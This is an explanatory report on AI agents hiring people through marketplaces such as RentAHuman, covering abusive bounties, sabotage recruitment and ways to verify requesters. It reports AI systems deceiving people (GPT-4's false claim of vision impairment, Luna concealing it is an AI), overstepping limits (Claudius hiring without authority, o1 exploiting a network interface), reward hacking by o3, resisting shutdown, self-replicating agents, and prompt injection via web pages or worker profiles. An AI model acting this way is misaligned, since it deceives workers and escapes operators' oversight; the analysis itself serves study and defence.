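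An agent might also hire people in ways that its operator did not expect or approve. The evidence for this, the Clawdia and Cursor Agent accounts, is only suggestive because people may have been directing them. Neither account asked for anything plainly harmful.

Finally, an outsider might hijack an agent by planting instructions in something it reads, such as a web page, which security researchers call prompt injection. A hijacked agent with access to RentAHuman could hire people for the attacker, possibly with its operator's money. Mehta and Deshkumar saw no case of this, but other researchers have made prompt injection work against real applications. Workers could also try it by putting instructions in their profiles, which an agent has to read when choosing whom to hire.

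Nothing in the February sample needs an explanation more exotic than a malicious person.

### Six kinds of abuse

The two coders sorted the abusive bounties into six classes. Prices are per worker.

| Kind of abuse | Bounties | Median price | Most spots on one bounty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account fraud | 8 | $13 | 100 |
| Impersonation | 4 | $60 an hour | 1 |
| Reconnaissance | 12 | $10 | 10 |
| Social media manipulation | 5 | $1 | 500 |
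| Help with login codes | 1 | $60 | 1 |
| Referral fraud | 5 | $4 | 50 |

Account fraud here means creating accounts in bulk on other companies' services. Requesters typically offered $12 to $15 per account. One bounty offered $150 for a verified account on a financial platform, and 35 people applied. Mehta and Deshkumar compare it to the recruitment of money mules, people who let criminals move money through accounts in their names.

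The impersonation bounties offered payment for acting under someone else's professional identity. In the clearest case, the worker would have attended job interviews and then daily team meetings as another person. The requester expected the job to take 30 hours and pay $1,800 in total, which is little compared with a software engineer's salary. A related bounty drew 72 applications.

In referral fraud, requesters offered workers $3 to $5 to open accounts on cryptocurrency and other financial platforms so that the requester could collect a bonus. Workers had to pass the platforms' identity checks themselves. The only bounty involving one-time login codes drew 79 applications. Social media manipulation was the cheapest class per worker, at about a dollar for a follow.

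Reconnaissance, or gathering information about a place or person before an attack, is the largest class and the least convincing. Seven of its twelve bounties were GroundAssist's calls to a public library about opening hours. Another asked for photographs of a glacier, and the coders also put Clawdia's cold drink here. Mehta and Deshkumar reason that a system for checking a library's hours could also check whether staff are present at a more sensitive site. This is true, but by that standard almost any request for information is reconnaissance. One bounty clearly belongs in the class. It asked a worker to track down a named person in San Francisco and approach them, and it is probably the most worrying in the sample, though it is easy to miss among the twelve.

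The totals are also uncertain. The six classes add up to 35, which may be only 33 different bounties because two were each put in two classes. But when Mehta and Deshkumar test a set of screening rules, they count 51 abusive bounties. The coders were supposed to put every abusive bounty into a class, and the paper does not explain why the counts differ. Abuse therefore made up between 11% and 17% of the board. Without the library calls and the drink, the lower figure falls to about 8%.

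The paper's summary also mistakenly gives $25 per worker as the median price for all six kinds of abuse. That figure is the median for all jobs on the board, including honest ones.

As far as the descriptions show, at most five of the 35 bounties required a worker to go anywhere: the glacier photographs, the search for the person in San Francisco, the drink, and perhaps two reconnaissance bounties that the paper does not describe. Workers could do the rest with a phone or a computer. The bounties therefore give little support to the paper's main argument, which is about physical reach.

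Software did not play an especially large part in the worst bounties. At least 17 of the 35 came through the API or MCP, compared with about a third of all bounties on the board. Without the library calls, the glacier and the drink, the count falls to 8 out of 26, which is close to the board's average. Some of the account fraud also came through API keys, so the real share is somewhat higher, but the paper gives no number.

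These are all offers to pay, and the paper does not report how many workers requesters accepted in each class. Fake engagement is the most likely to have been carried out at any significant scale, because a few large campaigns, mostly for likes and follows, accounted for most of the filled spots.

There is no later count. YeckehZaare recorded what the May listings required of workers, but did not judge whether the tasks were abusive. His third coder flagged 356 of the 981 listings for a review of sensitive content. A listing can be sensitive without being abusive, and he kept all the flagged listings in the study.

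### The same jobs on older sites

People were buying most of these services online long before AI agents existed. In *Dirty Jobs* (2011), Motoyama, McCoy and colleagues labelled 2,000 randomly chosen jobs from Freelancer.com, a large freelance marketplace, and classed 29.2% as "dirty", meaning the work served to abuse another online service.

The Freelancer.com figure is well above even the highest figure for RentAHuman, but the two studies counted different things. More than half of the dirty jobs on Freelancer.com were attempts to influence search engines, for example with mass-produced articles, and none of the six classes in the RentAHuman study covers such jobs. It is fairer to compare the kinds of job that appear in both studies. Account creation made up 1.8% of the Freelancer.com sample and 2.6% of the RentAHuman one, and buying social media connections made up 1.7% of each. The RentAHuman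 percentages are based on only eight and five bounties, so the close match is partly luck. Still, there is no sign that a marketplace built for agents attracted much more of this work than one built for people.

Paid CAPTCHA solving is an even closer precedent. CAPTCHAs are puzzles websites use to keep out automated programs, and by 2010 there was an established trade in having people solve them for as little as $1 per thousand. A program that got stuck on a puzzle could pass it to a worker, receive the answer and carry on. Mehta and Deshkumar also make this comparison, arguing that RentAHuman makes human physical action available to programs, as CAPTCHA services did with human eyesight.

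RentAHuman is not cheaper than these older markets. Creating an account usually requires a code sent by text message to a working phone number, and vendors sell these verifications in bulk. They cost an average of $0.26 in the United States and $0.10 in the United Kingdom in the year to July 2025, according to the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*. RentAHuman's requesters were offering $12 to $15 an account, around fifty times the US price of a verification.

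The comparison isn't exact, because a verification is only one part of an account and many verifications fail. When the Cambridge researchers tried to verify fake American Facebook accounts, they succeeded 21% of the time with one large vendor and over 90% of the time with another. But even if four in five failed, a working verification would cost under $1.50. The same price gap appears for social media follows. Motoyama and colleagues found that a thousand Facebook "friends" cost $26 in 2011. A thousand follows on RentAHuman would cost about $1,000.

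A requester might pay more to avoid bot detection. Mehta and Deshkumar point out that social networks detect bots by their behavior, and that a real person with a real account behaves like a person. Some requesters may also not have known where to find the cheaper vendors.

This suggests that RentAHuman's advantage is convenience, and Mehta and Deshkumar stress that using it takes no knowledge of the dark web. But Freelancer.com didn't require that knowledge either, and in 2011 it asked new users only for a valid email address. The difference also looks small in Mehta and Deshkumar's own comparison, which judges each type of marketplace on five properties: easy access for programs, presence on the public web, escrow, physical reach and acceptance of any kind of task. RentAHuman has all five. Fiverr and Upwork fully have three and partly have the other two, easy access for programs and physical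 reach. TaskRabbit, which is built around physical errands, is not in the comparison.

The new development is a market for physical errands that was designed for software to use, but in February the people misusing RentAHuman barely used the features meant for software.

### Hiring strangers for sabotage and violence

In Europe, people already use messaging apps to hire strangers for physical crimes. *Responding to Russian Sabotage Financing*, a paper from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes how Russian handlers recruit what it calls "disposable" agents. It draws on a November 2025 workshop with police, journalists and researchers, some of whom had posed as recruits. The recruiters asked them for a copy of a passport or a few personal details, verified nothing, and then offered a list of tasks to choose from. Handlers have offered as little as a few dollars to spray graffiti and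 $400 to put up a camera, while the gravest crimes, including murder, could bring up to $10,000. Handlers often do not pay. The 18-year-old who set fire to an IKEA store in Lithuania in 2024 was promised €10,000 and received a used car.

*More of the Same. Russia's Crime-Terror Nexus* (2026), from the ICCT, a counter-terrorism institute in The Hague, counts 151 incidents and 172 perpetrators between February 2022 and February 2026. About 95% of the perpetrators were ordinary citizens with no formal link to Russian intelligence, and money was by far the most common motive. Handlers often started recruits on a small errand for very little pay, then moved them on to arson or explosives. Some of the youngest recruits did not know who the client was.

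Criminal gangs recruit in a similar way, using social media to hire people, many of them young, for attacks ranging from assault to murder. An international task force targeting these groups made 280 arrests in its first year, according to figures from Europol, the European Union's police agency, in the Associated Press' *Europol task force nets 280 arrests as 'violence for hire' spreads* (2026).

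These cases are evidence that this kind of hiring doesn't depend on agents or marketplaces. A handler with a phone can already find a stranger in another country, explain almost nothing and pay very little. The cases also remove one possible reason to doubt the warnings, that too few people would accept such work.

### What an agent adds

EL PACCTO 2.0 is a European Union programme that works with Latin America and the Caribbean on organised crime. Its *Study on the recruitment of organised crime through AI* concludes that AI does not change the logic of how criminal organisations recruit, but lets them recruit faster and on a larger scale, with less money, less skill and fewer languages.

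On RentAHuman, an agent would save the recruiter time. One bounty in February drew 7,815 applications. One person would need weeks to read and answer them all, but an agent could do it within a day, in whatever languages the applicants preferred. The agent would still have to offer enough to attract workers, and prices that month were not low. An attacker who wanted many small jobs done in many cities would benefit most from the time saved.

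Replacing the recruiter with an agent could also protect the people behind a crime. The international task force arrested 193 suspects in its first six months, and TechRadar's *Europol cracks down on violence-as-a-service network* lists recruiters among them. An agent cannot go to prison or testify against whoever instructed it. Someone still has to run and fund the agent, though, so investigators would lose the recruiter as a suspect and witness but could still pursue the others involved.

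An agent can post a bounty in seconds, but it then has to wait for a person to apply and travel, so its speed matters less than it might seem. Nobody had collected the San Francisco parcel after two days. This unreliability might not matter much to some attackers. Kinga Redlowska, a co-author of the sabotage paper, argues in RUSI's *Russia’s ‘disposable’ saboteurs spread chaos across Europe* (2026) that even failed attacks serve Russia's aims, because they create fear and drain security resources.

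A public marketplace is otherwise a poor place to arrange a serious crime. Anyone, including the police, can read the bounties, and the platform and its payment company keep records. Handlers of saboteurs prefer cryptocurrency partly because it lets them avoid identity checks, according to RUSI. RentAHuman also accepts a cryptocurrency, but the site is still an intermediary between the two sides. Personal ties, which a bounty doesn't provide, also seem to matter more in this kind of crime than the phrase "gig economy" suggests. ICCT found that about 90% of perpetrators acted with at least one other person, and that handlers often worked through friends, prison contacts and acquaintances from before the war.

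The better argument for concern is that harmful errands can look innocent. RUSI counts photographing infrastructure and carrying materials as sabotage when they form part of a hostile operation. In December 2026, RentAHuman suggested on its home page that customers send someone to "inspect a storefront, collect a package, or document an event". Honest customers often need such errands, so they make good cover. If a stranger on Telegram offers money for photographs of a depot, the recipient may wonder why. The same request would hardly stand out on a site that, as Semafor noted in February, had advertised $30 an hour for counting pigeons in Washington. But a human requester benefits from this cover as much as an agent does, because it comes from the marketplace's unusual mix of jobs.

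In more ambitious predictions, the agent also plans the crime. In March 2025, before any of these marketplaces opened, Europol warned that fully autonomous AI might lead to "entirely AI-controlled criminal networks", according to the security news site teiss. In *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, Krook (2026) compares a future agent to the planner in a heist film, who assembles a team and tells each member only what they need to know. He regards RentAHuman as a prototype that proves this arrangement can be built. He wrongly dates the site to 2025 and credits a different developer, but his argument does not depend on these details.

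Krook offers no example of an agent hiring people for a crime. The closest real case he discusses is that of Jaswant Singh Chail, who in 2021 took a crossbow into the grounds of a royal residence after a chatbot encouraged his plan to kill the Queen. The chatbot did not propose the plan or pay him. The case shows that software can encourage somebody who already intends a crime, but it is not evidence that software can organise a group of strangers with no criminal intent.

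### Incidents so far

As of early December 2026, there appear to be no public reports of a crime, injury or prosecution tied to RentAHuman or a similar marketplace, or of an official warning that names one. Early press coverage was mostly about odd jobs. In one case mentioned by Semafor, an agent helping to run a convention paid someone to bring more beer when supplies ran low.

This is some evidence against the more alarming predictions. Reporters have followed the site closely since it opened, and an assault ordered by an AI would have been a huge story. But the site has handled few jobs. In March the company claimed about 5,500 finished jobs, and the total was presumably higher by December. Even if one job in 5,000 led to a serious crime, which would be a terrible record, there would be about a one-in-three chance of finding none among 5,500.

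Such crimes also take a long time to come to light. ICCT's February update added 41 incidents to its list, and 29 of them were older cases it had missed, most from 2024. Many became public only when an investigation ended or new evidence pointed to Russia. If somebody used RentAHuman to arrange sabotage in the spring of 2026, the public might not learn of it until 2027 or later.

The lack of news reports about the kinds of abuse that researchers did find is almost no evidence that they are rare. A company that discovers a fake account usually can't tell that someone was paid $15 to create it, and people don't report paid followers to the police.

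## Could an AI agent hire people for ends its user never set?

An AI agent could in principle hire someone for a purpose its operator never gave it and might have forbidden, but nobody has documented a case. The harmful bounties on RentAHuman can all be explained as the work of people who wanted what they asked for.

An AI agent could hire people to pursue a goal of its own, or it could hire them without approval to pursue the goal its operator gave it. Nearly all the existing evidence is about agents using unapproved means to pursue assigned goals.

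### The argument from embodiment

A misdirected AI can send messages and move money, and a marketplace with an API lets it use those abilities to hire someone to carry a parcel or open a door. This weakens one traditional reason for not worrying much about such an AI, which is that it has no body. Mehta and Deshkumar describe a related assumption in computer security, that attackers who need something done in person have to find accomplices through slow channels such as dark-web forums, encrypted chats or personal contacts. Hiring through the marketplace removes much of that delay.

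The missing body was never a complete safeguard. Fraud and hacking don't require one, and people have long taken instructions from strangers by email. Hired workers weaken a limit that was already leaky. For this to become dangerous, several things have to be true together:

1. The agent does something its operator did not ask for.
2. It has access to a marketplace and an account there.
3. It can spend money without somebody approving each payment.
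4. It is competent enough to choose useful tasks, describe them properly and use the results.
5. The workers comply.

The agent needs very little competence or money to have someone photograph a building, but it needs a lot of both to run a campaign involving dozens of strangers over several months.

### The GPT-4 test of 2023

The best-known example of an AI hiring a person predates these marketplaces. Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, researchers at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, tested whether the model could get a TaskRabbit worker to help it past a CAPTCHA. The worker asked, half joking, whether the customer was a robot. GPT-4 answered, "No, I'm not a robot. I have a vision impairment", and the worker helped. The model had first reasoned that it should not reveal what it was and should invent an excuse, according to OpenAI's description, which Cox quotes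 in Vice.

The researchers helped GPT-4 hire the worker. They suggested TaskRabbit and prompted the model to reason out loud. A researcher carried out the browser commands it wrote, such as "click on Send". According to *How the Alignment Research Center Maligned GPT-4*, a critical essay on Substack, ARC also gave GPT-4 what it needed to pay the worker. The job was to open an account with 2Captcha, a CAPTCHA-solving service.

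GPT-4 appears less capable in ARC's log than in the popular story. It sent the worker an email address and a password for the new account, and the worker replied "Its done!" The model then tried to log in and ran into another CAPTCHA. Its plan was to delegate this one to another copy of itself, which would have been no better at solving it. The researcher then intervened and had to remind the model that it could ask a person.

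So people chose the goal, the method and the marketplace, and paid for the work. The model came up with the false excuse on its own. The test is good evidence that a 2023 model would deceive a worker to finish a job, but no evidence that a model would hire someone for a purpose of its own. The same research group, now called METR, later named the broader ability it was looking for "autonomous replication and adaptation". *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023) defines this as acquiring resources, making copies of oneself and adapting to new challenges.

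Since then, companies have built products that provide most of the help the researchers gave. RentAHuman's MCP server does the job of the person who clicked the buttons, and an agent can register there on its own. The agent also has less reason to lie about being an AI, because the site advertises that AI agents hire people. Agents don't always need someone to suggest hiring either, judging by the ones that posted job ads on Upwork.

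### Project Vend

More recent evidence comes from experiments in which agents ran small businesses and needed people for the physical work. Andon Labs, a San Francisco company that tests AI safety, has run most of them. The first was a shop in the office of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. It consisted of a small refrigerator, some baskets and an iPad for payment.

Anthropic's *Project Vend*, published in June 2025, describes the first month. Claudius, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 3.7, had to make a profit. It chose the stock, set prices and talked to customers over Slack, an office chat program. Its instructions described it as a "digital agent" that could pay people at Andon Labs an hourly fee to restock or inspect the machine. It requested this help with an email tool that could not send real emails, so it could not reach any other supplier of labour.

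Claudius lost money. It sold metal cubes below cost, gave away discounts and for a time told customers to pay into an account that did not exist. One afternoon it reported discussing restocking with "Sarah" at Andon Labs, a person who did not exist. When an employee pointed this out, Claudius threatened to find "alternative options for restocking services". By the next morning it was promising to put on a blue blazer and deliver products in person.

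This episode suggests that an agent could hire people for something nobody wanted just because it was wrong about what was going on, even if it had no hidden goal. Claudius could not act on its threat, but an agent with RentAHuman's tools could have found a replacement in a few tool calls.

Anthropic's second *Project Vend* report (December 2025) covers a longer trial with newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5. Claudius now had a customer database, better inventory records and a web browser. It still had no way to make payments, so a person had to approve every purchase. Weeks with losses largely disappeared.

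In this phase Claudius tried to hire an employee who claimed to have seen people taking things from the fridge without paying. It asked the employee to become its security officer and began negotiating an hourly wage. Another employee pointed out that Claudius had no authority to employ anyone, and that its offer of $10 an hour was well below California's minimum wage. Claudius backed off and replied that its chief executive would have to approve the job.

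The chief executive, Seymour Cash, was another AI agent based on the same model as Claudius. When Claudius asked to treat customers leniently, Cash agreed about eight times as often as it refused. An agent like that is not a reliable safeguard against unauthorised hires.

The closest documented case is the security job, in which Claudius had a legitimate goal, protecting the shop, but started hiring without permission. It stopped as soon as a colleague objected, but that colleague was reading the same chat and knew the limits of its authority, which an applicant on a marketplace would not. Anthropic's staff had also spent months trying to make Claudius misbehave, so one such incident is weak evidence of how often an ordinary agent would do this.

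### Agents that hired staff

In 2026 Andon Labs moved on to businesses where hiring was part of the agent's job. It signed a three-year lease on a shop in San Francisco and gave Luna, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, $100,000, a company card and internet access, with instructions to open a store and make a profit. The store, Andon Market, opened in April.

Luna wrote the job advertisements, posted them on Indeed and other sites, and interviewed about 20 people by phone. Andon Labs co-founder Lukas Petersson told Good Morning America that Luna sometimes offered a job after about three minutes, and that the founders only observed the hiring. Luna hired two full-time workers, according to *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026), while Pirate Wires counts three employees, including a part-timer.

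Luna sometimes told applicants that it was an AI only if they asked. The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* quotes its explanation that being run by an AI is "not something I'd lead with in a job listing", because this might put off good candidates. This is milder than GPT-4's false claim of eye trouble, but in both cases the agent withheld a fact that the worker would probably have wanted to know, because it might get in the way of the task. An agent can withhold information for this reason without being given a bad goal.

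Luna was worse at managing people than at hiring them. One worker was late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier but lost track of it. It recommended dismissal only after Andon Labs told it in August to look up its own rules and consider whether the worker was still suitable. People at the company reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. The Next Web concludes that every important decision so far had followed a human prompt. This seems too strong, since the founders say they left the hiring to Luna.

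The shop has not made a profit. When a reporter from the news site SFGate visited, Luna's $100,000 had shrunk to $60,000, and revenue was far below the cost of running the AI, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

The company's café in Stockholm had similar problems. An Andon Labs employee told Euronews (2026) that an agent called Mona, running on Google's Gemini, applied for the permits, advertised for baristas on Indeed and LinkedIn, interviewed applicants by phone and chose whom to hire. The café opened in mid-April with a budget of more than $21,000. By early May it had made about $5,700 in food and drink sales and had less than $5,000 of the budget left, according to Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* (2026). Some of the spending was presumably on one-off costs.

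PC Gamer reports that Mona often messaged the baristas when they were off duty and sometimes forgot to order bread. In *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, Willison (2026) quotes Andon Labs as saying that Mona bought 120 eggs for the café, which has no stove. When the staff pointed out the missing stove, Mona suggested using the high-speed oven, and they said the eggs would probably explode.

These agents could recruit people, but they were poor at working out what the physical job needed. Luna tried to hire a painter for its San Francisco shop front but picked one in Afghanistan, apparently because it had trouble navigating a list of locations. In the café, employees who knew the place and wanted it to succeed caught the agent's mistakes. An agent secretly using strangers for a complicated plan would not have that help.

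I would not rely on this incompetence for long, because Claudius improved considerably within a year and newer models are better than the ones used in the trials.

### Working around restrictions

There is also evidence from outside these experiments that agents sometimes exceed their instructions. OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024) describes a hacking exercise in which the target system failed to start because of a bug. The model scanned the network, found a misconfigured control interface, and used it to start a new copy of the target that printed the answer. OpenAI called this benign but saw elements of power seeking in it, because the model had gathered more resources when its goal proved impossible. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that OpenAI's o3, asked to write a faster program, took the answer from the scoring software and interfered with the timing.

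These incidents did not involve hiring people, but hiring someone can be a way around a restriction. For a few dollars, a person could use a website that blocks software or call an office that can only be reached by phone. An agent that tends to look for workarounds and has a hiring tool might hire someone without asking its user.

Another Andon Labs test had more mixed results. About 25 journalists at Fortune tried to mislead Vendo, an agent buying supplies for a conference. Lichtenberg reports that it refused to buy firearms or marijuana and rejected a forged letter claiming official approval. It also refused a journalist's instruction to shut itself down and hand control to a human. That refusal could have been reasonable, since the journalist may have had no authority over Vendo, and an agent that obeyed such a request from any customer would be easy to sabotage. Andon Labs could presumably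 still have switched it off.

### Agents as employers

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), expect AI to direct human work on a much larger scale, in a stage of "AI-directed human labour" before robots take over most physical work. AI would supply the plans and instructions, and people would carry them out. No agent would have to disobey its user for this to happen, since companies could adopt it simply because it is productive.

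Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, consider an agent that no longer needs an operator. They describe four levels of independence:

- At level 1, a sponsor pays for everything and can stop the agent by ending the program or cancelling its passwords.
- At level 2, the agent pays for itself. Its expected revenue is at least as high as its operating costs, or E[R] ≥ C_op. The costs include the language model, other tools, rented computers, transaction fees and failed attempts. Whoever hosts the agent can still shut it down.
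- At level 3, it copies itself to new computers faster than anyone can remove the copies.
- At level 4, it also changes its own strategies and code when conditions change.

Qu and colleagues write that such an agent could hire people through RentAHuman to keep itself running and growing. They also imagine one that hires people to distribute drugs. In their account, the agent keeps the broad goal its developer gave it, such as making money, but may discover that crime pays better than legal work. By then, the developer might have lost interest or be unable to stop it.

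By the paper's test, Luna and Mona are still at level 1, since neither covered its costs and Andon Labs could stop both. Qu and colleagues accept that agents are not yet reliable enough, and cite a 2025 benchmark result in which the agents they discuss completed 2.5% of freelance projects. Agents have improved a lot since then. Qu and colleagues reply to doubters that an agent would only need to be profitable at something narrow, and that controls by companies and governments would make such agents rarer without ruling them out. This is a reasonable defence of the claim that such agents are possible, but weaker support for calling them a "near-term possibility", because the paper gives no date or probability.

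### Money, records and workers

But an agent does not have to support itself to hire somebody. At RentAHuman's median price of $25 per worker, an agent with its operator's card or a funded wallet could pay for an errand. Requiring a person to approve each payment, as Anthropic did with Claudius, would block most unauthorised hires. But operators have a reason to drop this rule, because an agent is less useful if someone has to approve every purchase.

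Andon Labs now sells that kind of freedom through Pion, a platform announced in September that gives agents email, a phone, banking and a browser so they can run a company. The firm describes its aim as "Autonomous organizations without humans in the loop" on Y Combinator's *Andon Labs* page. It therefore has a commercial interest in showing that agents can manage businesses, though it has also been open about the agents' failures.

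Another objection is that hiring leaves records, so a public marketplace is a poor choice for an agent that needs to stay hidden, just as it is for a criminal. But records only expose the agent if somebody checks them, and an operator who has stopped supervising an agent may not notice a $25 charge. The worker may notice something odd but cannot contact an operator whose identity the site does not reveal.

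Workers might also refuse, though Andon Labs' trials provide little evidence of whether they would. Its employees knew who was behind the experiment, and the company guaranteed their pay. Even so, one clerk at Andon Market sometimes ignored Luna's requests to check something in the back because he did not want to leave the shop floor unattended.

People post most of the listings on RentAHuman, which suggests that agents currently rarely hire people without authorisation. Even if the agent Clawdia ordered the cold drink without being told to hire anyone, its operator may have been happy to get it.

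## Can anyone verify who is asking?

A worker on RentAHuman generally cannot verify who is asking. The worker sees a display name, and the listing does not have to identify the person or company behind it. The platform has more information, but when an agent signs itself up, that may be little more than an email address and a payment record.

Several groups have designed better checks, but they check different things. A badge reading "verified requester" could mean any of the following:

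1. The request comes from the same key as earlier ones.
2. It comes from a known make of software, such as a particular company's agent service.
3. The account belongs to an identified person or firm.
4. That person or firm authorised this task.
5. Nobody has hijacked the agent.

Any of these can be true without the others. A fraudster can use the same key for years, and an agent can be hijacked even if it belongs to an honest company that has passed every identity check.

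### What RentAHuman checks

YeckehZaare warns that the site's requester labels cannot show who designed or supervised a task. Display names cannot show this either. In February, one MCP account posted as "User", "Claude" and "AnalogLabor", which Mehta and Deshkumar think fits a program that rotates names to make the account harder to track. But a second MCP account, Cursor Agent, also posted as "User", so that name may just be what the software fills in when nobody chooses one. An account called Claude need not have anything to do with Anthropic, and two listings under one name may come from different people.

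The identifier behind the display name is harder to fake. Each MCP installation comes with a pair of cryptographic keys. The private key stays on the operator's computer and produces signatures, which anyone can check with the public key. A stranger would have to steal the private key to post under the identifier.

This shows that a requester has the same key as last time, but only if the requester wants to be recognised. According to the package's README on Pkg Stats, an agent can create, switch and delete identities with single tool calls, so an agent with a bad history can start again under a new identity within seconds.

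An ordinary API key identifies an account but not who is using it. Sazabi's customers, for example, give the company their RentAHuman key, which it stores and sends with the agent's requests. RentAHuman can tell whose account it is, but the key doesn't show whether the customer or the agent decided to hire someone.

RentAHuman has some kind of verification for requesters. An account must be verified before it can create additional API keys, and an agent can check whether its own account is verified. The README doesn't explain what verification involves or describe any way for workers to see whether a requester is verified. Some bounties carried a "certified" badge in February, but Mehta and Deshkumar found the badge on several of the problematic ones.

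RentAHuman's site has much more information about checking workers than about checking customers. In December, its home page had advice for customers to "Check profile verification" before choosing someone, but no similar advice for workers about customers.

Payment is probably the best evidence the platform has about its requesters. Banks have to identify their customers, so investigators can often trace a card payment to a person. Cryptocurrency, which API Evangelist lists as an alternative to cards, makes tracing harder. In February, 13 of the 303 bounties were priced in a cryptocurrency, though this doesn't show how the requesters paid. Workers can't see the payment records.

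Smaller marketplaces also check workers more than requesters. Human Pages activates agents as soon as they register, according to Glama, a directory of MCP servers. Posting a code on social media earns an agent a trust badge, but this is optional. Agents can also look up whether a worker has passed a "humanity" check. Open Skill Index's *Ravenclaw public* describes a similar lookup on another site, RentAPerson. HumanOps promises agents "verified human operators", meaning workers. Socket's *@humanops/mcp-server* shows that an agent can register there without logging in.

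Agentalent is the opposite kind of marketplace, where people hire AI agents. According to its *Trust & Safety* page, an agent's owner must submit identity documents, and the company confirms the owner's legal standing. These are the company's own claims, but the contrast with RentAHuman makes commercial sense, because a marketplace has most reason to check the side its paying customers worry about, and RentAHuman's paying customers are the requesters.

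RentAHuman could tell workers more about who is asking without any new technology. Mehta and Deshkumar recommend accurate labels and a note on each bounty showing whether it came through the website, the API or MCP. The server already records which of these was used.

### Recognising a key or a company

Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, propose a way for any website to recognise an agent. Meunier works at Cloudflare and Major at Google, and their document is a working draft at the IETF, which sets many of the internet's technical standards. The method has three steps:

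1. The company that provides an agent creates a pair of keys and publishes the public one at a web address.
2. The agent signs each request with the private key and includes the web address.
3. The website fetches the public key from that address and checks the signature.

A valid signature shows that whoever signed the request holds a key published at that address. If the address is on the domain of a company the website knows, it also shows whose service the agent uses. But as Meunier and Major point out, the operator could still be anyone, the agent could be harmful, and the request could have been made without anyone's approval. A large AI company's signature would look much the same for all its customers, including dishonest ones. The method is meant to help honest agents that want websites to recognise them, so it also can't stop anyone from abandoning one address and setting up another.

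An agent also doesn't have to sign the body of its request, although it must sign the name of the website it is contacting. In a request to create a bounty, the body would contain the task and the price. If a marketplace relied on the signature alone, someone who obtained a signed request could attach its signature to a different bounty until the signature expired. The draft recommends a lifetime of no more than 24 hours, which still leaves plenty of time for this. An agent can prevent this substitution by also signing a digital fingerprint of the body, and a hiring marketplace would have good reason to require it.

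Some services already use an earlier version of the format. The September 2026 draft is still work in progress and expires in March 2027.

A signature of this kind identifies a service, but investigators may need to know which agent hired somebody. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, 2024) proposes giving each instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session, an identifier and making information about it available to those who deal with it. Chan considers IDs most justified when an AI makes financial transactions or contacts real people, and an agent that hires a worker does both.

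*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) adds that an ID could link an agent to the sub-agents it creates, even across websites, which a login token for a single site can't do. If an agent used three marketplaces to hire people for parts of one job, a shared ID would connect its activity on all three. But the ID could also help attackers, since leaked records of an agent's activity would show them which agents are worth targeting.

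### Identifying a person or firm

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* uses the term "identity binding" for confirming someone's identity and linking it to an agent or its actions. It compares this to a car's licence plate, which can be traced to a driver through a registry. A trusted intermediary could keep the identity private unless there was a legal reason to release it, much as internet providers give customer information to police.

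This would suit a hiring marketplace. A worker who photographs a shop front benefits from knowing that somebody could find the customer if something went wrong, but doesn't need the customer's home address.

One problem is that people rent out their identities. In June 2025 Indicator, a publication about digital deception, reported that companies were renting people's ID-verified LinkedIn profiles. RentAHuman has hosted similar offers, including the $150 bounty for a verified account on a financial platform. Another service, NeedHuman, offers agents a person who can "accept ToS, create accounts, verify identity", according to Pkg Stats' *@needhuman/mcp-server* entry.

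If RentAHuman began checking requesters' identities, a dishonest requester could hire someone to pass the check, perhaps on RentAHuman itself. The records would then identify that person, who might have earned $15 and know nothing about the tasks posted later.

*Binding Biometrics with AI Agent Identifiers for Delegation of Authority* (2026) proposes a system that would make stolen accounts less useful. Each time a user gives an agent a job, the system takes a fresh biometric reading *b* and combines it with the agent's identifier *a* and the scope of the job *s* to create a token, *D* = Φ(*b*, *a*, *s*). A matching function, Ω, recovers the agent and the scope from the token only after the user passes a biometric check. A thief who had only a password could not create a valid token. But someone who rents out an account could also provide the reading, presumably for a higher fee.

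Front companies can also get around the check. A marketplace can confirm that a company is registered, but registration doesn't show who controls the company or whether it does any real business. JURIST's commentary on RentAHuman cites legal theorist Meir Dan-Cohen's warning from about forty years ago that a company could lose all its people without anyone noticing, because its products and paperwork would look the same.

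IETF's *Solo-Agent-Earn Registration* (2026), an early draft with no official standing, describes how an agent with no person or organisation behind it could register itself and earn money. A marketplace that required every requester to be traceable to a legal person would have to reject such an agent.

Much of the harm from identity checks would fall on honest users. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* warns that less anonymity can endanger people and discourage whistleblowers, and that hackers could steal the stored identity information. It concludes that identity binding isn't appropriate for every use of agents.

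Verification badges can also mislead. The same paper cites Edelman's 2009 study of TRUSTe, a company that sold privacy certificates to websites. Sites with a certificate were significantly less trustworthy than sites without one, apparently because the worse sites had more reason to want one. RentAHuman's "certified" badge could have the same problem, though nobody has published how requesters got it.

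### Showing that someone authorised the task

Even if a marketplace knows whose agent is asking, the agent may be exceeding its instructions. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes a credential that states what the agent may do. The proposal builds on OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, the standards behind the "log in with Google" buttons on many websites.

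Suppose a manager at a property firm wants photographs of ten empty shops and leaves the hiring to an agent. RentAHuman's public documentation doesn't mention credentials of this kind, so the example is hypothetical:

1. The manager logs in to an identity provider, such as the service that handles the firm's office accounts. The provider signs an ID token, a small file that says who she is.
2. She registers the agent with the provider. An agent-ID token gives the agent a unique identifier and can describe its abilities and limitations.
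3. She signs a delegation token that refers to both of the other tokens and sets limits, such as photo bounties only, $25 each, $250 in total, until Friday. It can include an address where websites can check whether she has withdrawn it.
4. The agent presents the tokens when it posts a bounty. The marketplace checks the signatures, the expiry date and whether the bounty is within the limits.

If everything checks out, the marketplace knows that the provider vouches for the manager, that she chose this agent, and that she allowed this kind of bounty. It could tell the worker all this without revealing the manager's name.

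But the marketplace doesn't know whether she has seen the bounty, because the agent wrote the task after she signed a set of limits. The marketplace also depends on how well the provider checked her identity, and South and colleagues accept that this check may be no more than a link to an email account. The signatures also don't show why she wants the photographs.

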